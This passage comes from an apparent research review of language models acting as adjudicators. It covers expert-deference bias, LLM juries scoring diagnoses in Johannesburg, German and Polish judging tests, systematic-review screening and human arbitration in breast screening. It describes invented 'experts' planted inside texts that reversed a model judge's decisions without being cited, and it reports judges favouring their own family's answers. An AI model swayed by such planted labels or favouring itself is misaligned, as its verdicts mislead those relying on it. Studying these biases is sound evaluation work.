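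Most of this study changes what the clinician says, so it cannot separate the influence of the clinician's status from that of the content. In one part, the researchers changed only the description of the source, by adding a statement like "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's list. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, the adversarial list had lowered the share of runs with the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the added statement removed this loss without reducing the benefit of the expert's list. The clinician's apparent confidence had evidently influenced the models, along with the medical content.

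### Apologies and invented experts

A model that sounds deferential may not have changed its mind. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) sort users' objections into six types. A user can dispute the facts, the evidence, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, its right to give advice, or the harm its advice might do. The researchers then classify each reply in four ways:

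- whether the model keeps, softens, drops or replaces its claim
- whether it treats itself, the user or an outside expert as the authority
- whether it soothes the user, stays neutral or pushes back
- what support it offers, from bare assertion to a named source.

They applied this scheme to 32,340 replies from 14 models. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, although they apologised to, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85%. They still kept the claim in 59% of the replies that contained an explicit apology. Anyone checking an adjudicator for deference therefore has to look at its decisions, because apologies and praise don't reliably show that it has changed its answer.

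The models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, but in only 6% of replies to factual questions. They dropped or softened their advice more often when the user said they were not qualified to give it, even though this objection offers no evidence about the advice. They kept their advice more often when the user asked for evidence. Each conversation was between a model and one user, so the results show that models often defer to professionals in medicine and law, but not how they would treat a professional who disagreed with another AI.

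Sometimes a bare claim of expertise is enough to change a model's answer. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 398 comparisons between stories by ten-year-olds. Teachers had already judged the same pairs. The company then added two invented experts to the prompt, who always preferred the story the teachers had judged weaker. Claude reversed 75% of its decisions, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%.

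In a smaller test, the company put the invented experts inside the stories, ending one with two "experts" praising it and the other with two criticising it. Claude switched to the praised story and cited its organisation and accuracy, without mentioning the experts. The model is from 2024, and newer ones may resist this trick better. But the test shows that an answer can include its own expert label, even if whoever runs the adjudication adds none, and that the adjudicator's explanation may not reveal the label's influence.

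### When deference is sensible

A model that ignores experts who are usually right loses useful information. Bajaj and Tiganj made their experts right only half the time but did not tell the models. Suppose instead that each expert is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. Each expert then multiplies the odds that their answer is correct by 4, so nine who agree multiply the odds by 4⁹, or about 262,000. Under that assumption, even a model with 99% confidence in its own answer should switch to theirs. By that standard, the models followed the nine experts too rarely. Real experts share errors, which makes the true figure much lower, but unanimous experts would still be strong evidence.

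The calculation is different when one expert faces one AI system. What matters then is how often the expert is right in disputes between the two:

odds that the expert is right = (expert's share of past disputes / AI's share) × odds from the adjudicator's own reading of the case.

If the expert is right in 70% of disputes, the first term is 7/3. An adjudicator whose own reading favours the AI by 9 to 1 should then still side with the AI, by about 4 to 1, but one whose reading favours the AI by only 3 to 2 should side with the expert. A useful label should therefore change the verdict only in close cases. If the AI is right in 70% of disputes instead, the same deference to the expert makes verdicts in close cases less accurate. An adjudicator cannot tell from a job title which party is right more often. If both parties have answered the same yes/no questions, their overall accuracy shows who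 is right in more of the disputes, but the size of that advantage also depends on how often they disagree. An expert who is 2 points more accurate than the AI is right in 70% of disputes if the two disagree on 5% of cases, but in only 55% if they disagree on 20%.

Deference to experts is a bias only to the extent that their track record doesn't justify it. These experiments deliberately made the expert label unrelated to accuracy, so they show that the label influences models, but not whether that influence would do harm in a real hospital.

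A better test is whether models adjust their trust when they learn how reliable a source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tried this on multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt suggested an answer and gave the accuracy, r, of the predictor it came from. If the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the suggestion should change the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of its odds) by

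log(3r / (1 − r)).

The shift towards the suggested answer should be zero when the predictor's accuracy, r, is 25%, the same as guessing, and negative below that. Raising r from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.89. The actual increase was 1.46 in a small Qwen model and 0.40 in a small Gemma model. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero. They also moved towards answers attributed to the user's dog, though less than towards a professor's. So a model can follow a suggestion without treating its source as an authority.

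Larger and newer models are much better at using evidence about reliability. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested models by showing them ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. One party had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet on one of them. The paper's regression estimates that the larger 2024 models bet on the better predictor about 97% of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 68% when it was the human. When asked directly, however, the same models rated human experts as more trustworthy. The larger GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models, tested in January 2026, bet on the better predictor more than 96% of the time in both cases, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was no longer clearly distinguishable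 from chance.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) used a harder test. In 324 scenarios, a model had to decide when to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts described how the partners behaved and what each action cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice 99% of the time, and six other models made it between 81% and 93% of the time. Several of those six chose to check even when the result could not have changed their decision.

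A strong model can therefore weigh a source's record well when given one. Without a record, it has to rely on cruder signals. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse models' preference for a more credible one. A model that weighs track records well can also still favour its own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in Chu and Huang's test, showed the largest such bias in Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings.

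## Trials in which models stood in for expert panels

A direct test of a model adjudicator needs an expert and an AI system that disagree about real cases, a language model that settles the disagreements without knowing the correct answers, and a reference standard that later shows who was right. The closest trials each lack at least one of these. In some, the researchers gave the model judge the correct answer. In others, machines wrote all the answers being judged, or people settled the disagreements.

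### A jury of models in Johannesburg

Rouillard and colleagues' jury is the closest of these to a panel of experts. For each of 300 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, two specialists studied the records separately, then met and agreed on a diagnosis. The jury scored other diagnoses of the same patients by comparing them with the specialists' answer. Ward doctors who had treated the patients made 300 of these diagnoses, and language models made 3,034.

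The three jurors, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on up to four criteria: the diagnosis itself, the differential diagnosis, the clinical reasoning and safety. The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could have explained the symptoms when the patient arrived. The ward doctors' reasoning could not be scored because they had not recorded it. A higher safety score meant that less harm would follow if doctors treated the patient based on that diagnosis.

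To check the jury, the specialists scored 300 diagnoses from the models and 30 from the ward doctors. A second panel of specialists re-scored 30 of the models' diagnoses. Like the jury, the second panel saw the first panel's answer but not the patient's records.

| Score | Jury's average, compared with first panel | Second panel's average, compared with first panel | Jury's rank correlation with first panel | Second panel's rank correlation with first panel |
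|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −0.89 | −0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | −1.30 | −0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | −0.99 | −0.67 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Safety | −0.93 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury was about a point stricter than the first panel. But its rank correlations with the first panel were higher than the second panel's, so its ordering of the diagnoses was closer to the first panel's. The second panel's figures are very uncertain because they come from only 30 diagnoses. Its correlation of 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67.

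The jury made severe errors on 4.2% of the diagnoses that the first panel considered dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2), and the second human panel on 16.7%. An error was severe if the evaluator scored such a diagnosis at least three points higher than the first panel had. The second panel's rate represents one or two mistakes, because it had scored only two of the nine diagnoses on which the paper lists a severe error by any evaluator. The jury's rate represents four mistakes in about 95 diagnoses.

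The jury's strictness also helped it on this measure. If the first panel gave a diagnosis a 2 for safety, another evaluator could make a severe error only by giving it a 5, which the jurors rarely did. A judge that gave every diagnosis a 3 would make no severe errors. The measure doesn't count the opposite mistake, calling a safe diagnosis dangerous, which a strict judge is more likely to make.

A jury of three models did no better than its best member. On its own, o3 made severe errors 3.2% of the time, less often than the jury, because the models often made the same mistakes.

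### What the jury knew

The jury had the specialists' answer and judged how closely another diagnosis matched it, which is much easier than diagnosing a patient. Adjudication is normally needed because no such answer is available.

A companion paper from the same project gives some idea of how the jurors would have managed without the specialists' answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including all three jurors, on diagnosing the 300 patients from their records and scans. The jury, marking strictly, gave the jurors' diagnoses average scores between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 5. A juror would therefore have had to rely on a view of the case that often differed appreciably from the specialists' view.

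The ten models also tended to do well and badly on the same patients, with an average correlation of about 0.59 between their scores. Some of this correlation must come from hard cases and mistakes in the specialists' answers, which would lower every model's score. But it also suggests that a juror working alone would often have been wrong about the same patients as the AI it was judging.

Both papers indicate that the jury saw the specialists' diagnosis, but they disagree about whether it also saw their reasoning. Rouillard and colleagues say that the prompt included the reasoning, while Bassett and colleagues say that it was left out.

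### Were the doctors and the models treated alike?

The jury scored each of the ten models higher than the ward doctors on at least 62% of patients, and GPT-5.1, the best model, on at least 79%. If the jury generally preferred machine-written text, some of this lead would come from that preference.

The models answered a prompt that the researchers had refined through six versions and that asked for everything the jury would score. The doctors wrote their notes while working on a busy ward, often without a structured differential diagnosis. They averaged 1.99 for that item, while GPT-5.1 averaged 3.04. The differential diagnosis makes up 20% of the overall score, so it accounts for about a quarter of GPT-5.1's 0.85-point lead. That part of the lead may largely reflect what the doctors had time to write down.

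Rouillard and colleagues tested for self-preference and found a difference of at most 0.041 points between a juror's scores for its own developer's models and its scores for other models. The test did not include the doctors, so it does not settle the question.

A better test would compare the jury's scores with the specialists', using the 30 ward diagnoses that the specialists scored. If the jury was one point stricter than the specialists on the models' diagnoses but a point and a half stricter on the ward's, it was biased against the doctors. Neither paper reports this comparison, and 30 diagnoses are probably too few for it. The result would be uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, judging by how widely the jury's scores differed from the specialists'. The ward's average score for the diagnosis itself was only 0.42 points below the models', so a bias large enough to explain the whole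 gap could go unnoticed.

The researchers corrected the jury's scores for strictness by fitting a curve that converts each juror's scores to the specialists' scale. But they fitted it to 300 model diagnoses and only 30 ward diagnoses, and applied the same curve to both. The correction would therefore not remove any extra harshness towards the ward's notes.

### Disputes between doctors and models

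The Johannesburg project also includes two sets of real disagreements between people and models. People settled both sets, so the results are better evidence of who tends to be right in such disputes than of how a model would decide them.

The first set contains 161 of the 300 patients, whom the researchers chose because the models' diagnoses conflicted most with the ward's. The specialists recorded their own diagnosis before they assessed the ward's or saw a model's, which made them a fairly independent third opinion. Over all 300 patients, they agreed with the ward's diagnosis for 163 and disagreed for 137. There is no matching count for the models, so the share of disputes that each side won is unknown. The jury's average scores give only a rough idea:

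| | Other 139 patients | 161 disputed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Ward doctors | 2.63 | 2.39 |

Bassett and colleagues conclude that the specialists sided with the models more often than with the ward. The models did score higher on the disputed patients, but their lead was nearly as large on the others. If the specialists had sided with the models in most of the disputes, the ward's score should have been much lower on the disputed patients than on the others, and the models' score about the same. Instead, both scores were about 0.2 points lower. Many of the disputed patients may have been hard to diagnose, with neither side close to the specialists' answer.

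For the second, smaller set, the researchers took the 20 patients on whom the models and the specialists disagreed most, and asked the two most senior panels to make new diagnoses. The jury then scored all the other diagnoses against the senior panels' answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29, the ten models together about 2.9, the original specialists 2.57 and the ward doctors 2.25. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists, although the difference was statistically clear for only two.

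This is the project's best evidence that the models could be right and an expert panel wrong, but it has several weaknesses. The senior panels saw both the specialists' and the models' diagnoses before deciding, and Bassett and colleagues do not mention hiding which diagnoses came from the models. The jury, not the senior doctors, decided how close each diagnosis came, so any preference it had for machine-written text would affect this result too. The paper gives average scores but not how many of the 20 disputes each side won.

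The models had also originally received the radiology reports as images too small to read. The researchers discovered this while analysing the 20 cases, and then reran all the models with readable reports. They had presumably picked the 20 cases using the diagnoses from the first run. The models therefore got a second attempt with better information, which the specialists did not.

Even without these problems, the result would not mean that the models diagnose patients better than the specialists do. If the specialists were right about 95% of the 300 patients, they would be wrong about 15, and most of those 15 could easily be among the 20 on whom every model disagreed with them. The specialists could then do much worse than the models in this comparison despite their high overall accuracy.

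But the disputed cases are what matter for adjudication, and the expert panel may often be wrong in disputes as extreme as these 20.

### German medical questions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested model judges against a panel of ten physicians. They took 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Five language models answered each question, and physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect. Nine language models then marked the same answers. Both the physicians and the model judges could see the flashcard's answer, which the instructions described as guidance, not a marking key.

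All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. On average, each physician agreed with the other nine's consensus 88.3% of the time. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the ten-physician consensus 87.8% of the time, so it was about as reliable as a typical physician on the panel. The worst, a small Gemma model, agreed 69.2% of the time.

Combining judges again helped very little. The researchers tried every panel of three, five or seven drawn from the seven better models. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the best panel scored 0.695 and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.694. Even that gain is probably overstated, because they chose the panel using the same 200 questions they scored it on.

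Two physicians judged the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions. They reached no clear verdict on 2,770 of the 18,000 answers, about 15%, and a tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of those. A model could break these ties instead, but Philipp and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with the physicians' only on the 200 shared questions. Answers that divide two physicians are probably harder than average, so a model that matches physicians overall might do worse on them. The models also reported being unable to judge an answer much less often than the physicians did, and the two best models never did.

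Unlike Rouillard and colleagues, Philipp and colleagues found clear signs of self-preference. Five of the judges had also answered the questions. For each of these, the researchers calculated

self-preference = share of its own answers it marked correct − average share of the same answers that judges from other families marked correct.

Four of the five models scored their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher than the other models did. The fifth, a small Qwen model, scored its own 4.4 points lower. Five of six comparisons between related models also showed favouritism, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

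These figures may exaggerate the bias, because the formula does not adjust for each judge's overall leniency. A judge that marked every model's answers 10 points too generously would show a self-preference of 10 points without favouring itself. Rouillard and colleagues' regression did adjust for each juror's overall strictness, which may partly explain why it found so little bias. The German judges were also mostly small, cheap models, and some may have repeated their own mistakes when marking.

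The physicians' verdicts could help separate these explanations by showing whether a judge wrongly passed its own answers more often than it did other models' answers. The researchers instead used the other judges as the baseline.

### A Polish legal exam

In Johannesburg the model judges were stricter than the experts, but Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, found a model judge far more lenient. They tested three language models on the exam that Poland uses to select members of its National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and draft a judgment. The official examiners marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o also marked them, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

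| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Examiners' mark for use of the law (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of the law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three failed on the examiners' marks and passed easily on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and the examiners gave similar marks for the 10 points for language and style, except that GPT-4o gave higher marks to Bielik, a small Polish model. Nearly all of the difference was in the marks for legal substance. The examiners found invented provisions, real provisions applied to the wrong issue, and reasoning that contradicted itself. GPT-4o gave all three judgments 28 out of 30 for using existing and applicable law.

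GPT-4o barely distinguished between the judgments. The examiners' scores spanned 29 points from best to worst, and GPT-4o's spanned 5. GPT-4o also ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's, while the examiners ranked them the other way round. Equal generosity to both sides would do no harm in a dispute, but with gaps this small, GPT-4o's choice between two of these judgments would have been close to a guess.

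Like the Johannesburg jury, GPT-4o had a correct answer to work from, but this did not help it much. Comparing two short diagnoses is mostly matching, whereas marking a legal judgment requires checking each citation and following the argument. GPT-4o seems to have accepted prose that looked right. The examiners told the researchers that the judgments had seemed legally valid to them too at first glance, and that the faults emerged only on closer reading.

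The experiment used only one case, three texts and one AI judge, GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The examiners also marked the machine-written judgments after the human candidates had finished, and presumably knew that machines had written them, which could have made the marking harsher. Most importantly, GPT-4o did not mark any judgments by human candidates, and it might have given those 90 as well. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o could not detect serious legal errors, but it cannot show whether GPT-4o would have favoured a machine's judgment over a lawyer's.

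### Choosing studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, and reviewers may have to read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to include. Often two people screen each abstract separately and then resolve their disagreements. The verdict is just "include" or "exclude", so researchers can easily use a model in place of one of the screeners or the person who resolves disagreements.

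Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, tested a model in the second role. They used 28 finished reviews containing 66,622 abstracts, so they already knew which studies belonged. Three cheap models, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered questions about whether each study met the review's criteria and explained their answers. The researchers combined the answers in several ways. The simplest, which they call majority voting, averaged the three models' scores. In another, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the answers and explanations and gave its own verdict. In a third, the same model graded the answers, and the grades determined how much each one counted.

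Each method ranks the abstracts from most to least promising. A good ranking lets reviewers stop early without missing much, which the researchers measured as

work saved = share of abstracts left unread when reviewers have found 95% of the relevant studies − 5%.

The 5% is what reviewers would save on average by reading in random order.

| Method | Work saved, 20 reviews of treatments | Work saved, 8 reviews of diagnostic tests |
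|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 48.1% | 52.9% |
| Averaging the three models | 60.6% | 68.0% |
| Adjudicator gives its own verdict | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Adjudicator grades the three answers | 52.5% | 59.3% |

Averaging saved the most work and cost about $111 in total, against about $1,613 for adjudication. Results varied widely between reviews, and the grading method did slightly better for diagnostic tests on another measure of ranking quality. Still, it is surprising that the adjudicator did not do better, since it was a stronger model than the three it was judging and had read their reasons. An average keeps some information that a single verdict loses, such as whether one model or all three thought a study relevant. The comparison also does not include Gemini 1.5 Pro screening on its own, so it is unclear whether reading the other answers helped it.

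The adjudicator may also have favored the model from its own family. It named Gemini 1.5 Flash the best of the three models in more than half of its decisions on diagnostic tests and about 45% of those on treatments. Some of this was deserved, since Flash saved the most work of the three. But GPT-4o Mini saved almost as much work on the treatment reviews (46.4%), and the adjudicator picked it about as often as the weaker Haiku. Akinseloyin and colleagues call this a potential bias, which seems fair, since they did not check which model was right in each decision.

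The three models also read one another's answers and could then change their own. Haiku, the weakest model, improved from 43.0% of the work saved to 59.9% on the treatment reviews. But the models' answers became more alike, and averaging them after the discussion saved less work than averaging them before it (58.9% on treatments and 57.9% on diagnostic tests).

All of these disputes were between models, but Kuang, Mendes Pereira and colleagues (2026) paired a person with a model in *Optimizing the Integration of AI in a Complex Systematic Literature Review*. The researchers, who work for the health-data company IQVIA, used the decisions of two human screeners as the standard and compared several cheaper arrangements with it. A system based on GPT-4 screened 862 abstracts, both alone and paired with a human.

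Working alone, the AI found about 90% of the studies that the two humans had included, but they had included only about 60% of the studies it selected. That works out to roughly 130 studies that the AI included and the humans rejected, and about 20 that it rejected and they included. At the next stage, where screeners read the full papers, the AI more often excluded too much. Of the papers it selected, 96% were right, but it missed 22% of those it should have kept. An adjudicator would therefore need to be more suspicious of the AI's inclusions when reading abstracts and of its exclusions when reading full papers.

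The human–AI pair did much better, agreeing with the standard on 94.1% of the abstracts and disagreeing on about 51. In 18 of those disagreements (about 35%), the researchers concluded that the two humans had been wrong and the pair right.

The 18 corrections are a form of discrepant analysis, since Kuang and colleagues report no check of the 811 or so abstracts on which the pair and the standard agreed. They also do not say whether the people who reviewed the disagreements knew which side had made each decision. The human in the pair may also have been one of the two whose decisions formed the standard, which would raise the agreement. The AI marked so many extra studies for inclusion that it and the human must often have disagreed, but Kuang and colleagues do not explain who settled those disputes or how often each side's decision was kept.

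## Screening records of human third readers

Breast-screening records show how human arbiters settle disputes between human readers. They are the baseline for disputes in which one reader is a machine.

### How programmes arrange arbitration

Of the 46 English centres in the trial behind *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 left disputes to a third reader and 33 to a group. In Norway, as Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, the two original readers discuss the case and consult a third radiologist only if they still disagree. At a centre in Dublin, three to five radiologists reviewed disputes at biweekly meetings, and some of them might already have read the mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*

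Programmes also differ in which cases they review. If both readers see an abnormality, English centres normally recall the woman without further discussion, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016). Some centres review these agreed recalls, and Norway reviews all of them. If both readers see nothing, the woman returns to routine screening.

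Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, which is known as blinding. Arbiters usually know more about the earlier decisions. In the Scottish service covered by *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, for example, the arbiter sees both readers' assessments.

Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) recommends that arbiters have more than two years' experience, read over 5,000 cases a year and work in the clinics that examine recalled women. But Hackney points out in *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units* that nobody has specified how sensitive or specific a third reader should be.

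### What happens to a lone recall

Martiniussen and colleagues' records can be used to calculate how accurate arbitration was. The records cover 487,118 Norwegian women, with two years of follow-up. Two radiologists scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a case was discordant if one gave a 1 and the other a 2 or higher.

| Decision on discordant cases | Cancer | No cancer found | Total |
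|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 697 | 8,113 | 8,810 |
| Dismissed | 340 | 26,668 | 27,008 |
| Total | 1,037 | 34,781 | 35,818 |

The table counts cancers that follow-up tests found in recalled women and cancers that doctors diagnosed in dismissed women before or at the next screen.

The consensus meetings dismissed 75% of the disputed cases, with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 77%. Dismissal was usually correct because only about 3% of the women with disputed readings had cancer, compared with about 17% of those whom both readers had scored 2 or higher. Even so, disputed cases accounted for 23% of all cancers found at screening. The share was 24% in *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), an earlier Norwegian study of more than a million screenings.

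The 67% estimate of the meetings' sensitivity is probably too low. Some of the 340 cancers may have been invisible at the time, or somewhere other than the spot that worried the reader. About 0.55% of the women whom both readers had passed also developed cancer. At that rate, the dismissed women would have had about 147 cancers anyway. Counting only the other 193 as misses raises the estimate to 78%.

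Smaller audits also show arbiters dismissing most disputed cases, though the proportion varies widely. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston reviewed two years of consensus meetings at one unit in Northern Ireland. A British audit, *The value of arbitration in a breast screening programme* (2004), describes a much stricter process.

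| Records | Disputed cases | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 (8%) |
| Dublin | about 2,400 | about 970 (40%) | 108 (11%) |
| Northern Ireland | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 (13%) |
| British audit, 2004 | 761 | 27 (4%) | 10 (37%) |

These rates are not directly comparable. A Norwegian radiologist could start a dispute by scoring a finding "probably benign", whereas a dispute in Dublin required one reader to want the woman referred. Readers disagreed on 7.4% of the Norwegian mammograms but only 1.3% of those in Dublin. Whether the 2004 unit's strictness was a good thing depends on how many of the other 734 women had cancer.

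The Dublin meetings apparently missed few cancers. Radiology Business reports eight missed interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screen and the next. With 108 cancers found, the sensitivity would be 93%, compared with 88% for Norway if only interval cancers count as misses. But the Irish researchers acknowledged that their records of interval cancers were poor, so the true sensitivity may be lower.

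### Recalls avoided and cancers lost

A Dutch study of 84,927 mammograms compared arbitration with recalling every woman about whom the readers disagreed. The screening programme had recalled all of these women, so doctors had already examined them when a third radiologist retrospectively reviewed the disputed mammograms and decided whom to recall. The programme had also alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading, so the women screened under each method should have been similar.

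| Reading method | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, all disputes recalled | 3.4% | 22.3% | 83.2% |
| Blinded, disputes arbitrated | 2.2% | 31.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded, all disputes recalled | 2.8% | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded, disputes arbitrated | 2.3% | 27.5% | 72.7% |

These percentages imply that arbitration with blinded reading would have avoided about 500 recalls and missed about 28 cancers. Without blinding, it would have avoided about 220 recalls and missed about 12 cancers. Both are roughly one missed cancer for every 18 recalls avoided.

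Under blinded reading, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women fell from 7.5 to 6.8. An arbiter who reviews only recalls can cancel them but not add any, so arbitration can only reduce this number. The researchers conclude that arbitration would not have affected the rate because the fall was not statistically significant, which is too reassuring. Recall had actually detected these cancers, so they are clearer losses than the 340 in Norway. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, likewise concluded that a panel may miss some of the cancers in disputed cases.

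One compromise is to arbitrate only the least suspicious recalls made by a single reader and recall the other women automatically. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues tested this in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* and report that it lowered the recall rate without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity. A small loss could have gone unnoticed, but the approach makes sense because strongly suspicious findings are risky to dismiss.

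The arbiters in the Dutch study knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. In a real clinic they might have been more cautious about dismissing a case, or more worried about recalling too many women.

### What blinding changes

Blinding had a large effect in the Dutch study. Blinded readers disagreed about 830 of the 1,452 women whom at least one of them wanted to recall, compared with 346 of 1,188 without blinding. The two groups were about the same size, but the unblinded group had about 220 more recalls that both readers wanted and 484 fewer that only one wanted. Second readers who knew the first reader's decision therefore seem to have copied some recalls and held back some of their own.

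Sensitivity fell when second readers held back from disagreeing with the first. When every dispute led to a recall, sensitivity was 83.2% with blinding and 76.0% without it. Blinded reading followed by arbitration had the same 76.0% sensitivity as unblinded reading, but recalled 2.2% of women instead of 2.8%. Letting the readers disagree openly and having a third person decide was therefore better than letting the second reader defer to the first.

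*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compares blinded and unblinded second reading for 1,119,191 English women, all at centres that arbitrated disagreements. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded to that decision and 33.0% if not. If that difference was entirely due to copying, about 2,200 women were recalled without the arbitration they would otherwise have had.

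English second readers apparently copied the first reader's recalls but not the normal results. When the first reader had passed a woman at her first screen, the second reader had a 2.3% chance of wanting a recall, with or without blinding. Most women get a normal result, so seeing one may not have told the second reader much. It is unclear why Dutch readers held back more.

After arbitration, English centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 82.4% and 82.6%. Blinded reading found more cancers in the Netherlands, where one reader's concern was enough for a recall, but was associated mainly with fewer false alarms in England, where an arbiter reviewed that concern.

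The English comparison is weaker because the centres chose whether to blind the second reader. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, yet they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09%, against 5.35%). Some of the difference may therefore come from the centres or their staff. But the results were similar within six centres that used both methods.

In the Scottish study, second readers started blinded but could choose to see the first reader's opinion. They agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves, and less often with those who were less experienced. A senior reader's mistake may therefore be less likely to reach an arbiter than a junior reader's.

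These studies measured influence only on second readers, but arbiters who see both earlier opinions, and perhaps who gave them, are probably susceptible to the same influence. The Norwegian meetings were even less independent, since the two people who disagreed tried to settle the dispute themselves.

### Which reader wins

Second readers find a substantial number of cancers that first readers miss. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, second readers wanted to recall 11,562 women whom the first reader had passed. Doctors found cancer in 627 of these women, who accounted for 9% of the 7,055 cancers detected. These cancers were smaller on average than the others (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm) and tended to be lower grade. They were also more often ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts (31% against 22%). Finding small cancers can help patients, but some of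 these cancers might never have caused harm.

In England, arbitration removed more recalls than the second reader added. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in 99,013 Dutch screenings without arbitration, the second reader found 82 more cancers but also added 612 recalls.

However, 627 overstates the net gain. The 7,055 excludes cancers in women whom the first reader wanted to recall but the arbiter dismissed. A first reader working alone would have recalled these women, so their cancers should be subtracted from the gain.

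Arbiters also seem to side with second readers more often. In Danish records of 257,671 screenings, the arbiter agreed with the second reader in 61% of 7,434 disputes and with the first in 44% (the categories evidently overlap a little). In the 2004 British audit, arbiters overruled 80% of first readers' recalls and 57% of second readers', though these figures are hard to reconcile with the 96% of cases they returned to routine screening.

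When two readers disagree, the second reader's judgement may deserve more weight. The counts in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* imply that doctors found cancer after 4.9% of recalls by the second reader alone, compared with 1.5% of recalls by the first reader alone. The researchers suggest that more experienced staff may tend to read second.

But this comparison has the same circularity as discrepant analysis. A recall requested by one reader alone can count as correct only if the arbiter upholds it and tests then find a cancer. If arbiters dismissed first readers' recalls too readily, they would also prevent the tests that could have proved those readers right. To separate readers' skill from arbiters' favouritism, researchers would need to follow up the women whose recalls were dismissed and record which reader had wanted to recall them. The same applies when an AI system is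 one of the readers.

### The cases nobody disputes

Reviewing agreed recalls can catch false alarms that two readers share. A European Commission guideline document notes a lack of published studies on this practice, but Martiniussen and colleagues' counts give some idea of the results. The Norwegian meetings dismissed 3,234 of 14,204 agreed positive cases (23%). Of the dismissed women, 54 (1.7%) were diagnosed with cancer by the next screen, only slightly more than the 1.3% among women dismissed after a dispute. Agreement between two readers was therefore far from proof that a woman needed more tests.

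The *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* describe two British units that also began reviewing agreed recalls. In Gateshead, recalls at first screens fell from 7.1% to 4.6%, but the national target for recalls changed at the same time. In Plymouth, they fell from 12.4% to 8.4%, while cancers found per 1,000 women rose from 6.2 to 13.8. Reviewing recalls cannot find additional cancers, so the rise must have had another cause, such as chance or better reading. The same factors may explain part of the fall in recalls.

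Cases that both readers judge normal are a bigger gap, because they don't go to arbitration. In Norway, both readers had judged the screen normal for 735 (81%) of the 911 women who later had an interval cancer. Only 97 (11%) had been cleared after a dispute, so even perfect arbitration of disputes could have caught at most that 11% earlier.

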